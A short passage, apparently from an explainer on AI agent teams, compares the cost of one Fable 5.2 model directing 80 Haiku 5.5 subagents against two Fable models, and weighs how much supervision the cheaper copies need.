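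A team like this combines quality and numbers. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work, including subagent tasks. If each agent uses the same number of tokens, a team of one Fable 5.2 directing 80 copies of Haiku 5.5 costs as much as two Fables. The 80 copies are worth the price of a second Fable if they can do the routine parts of the job without needing more supervision than it would.
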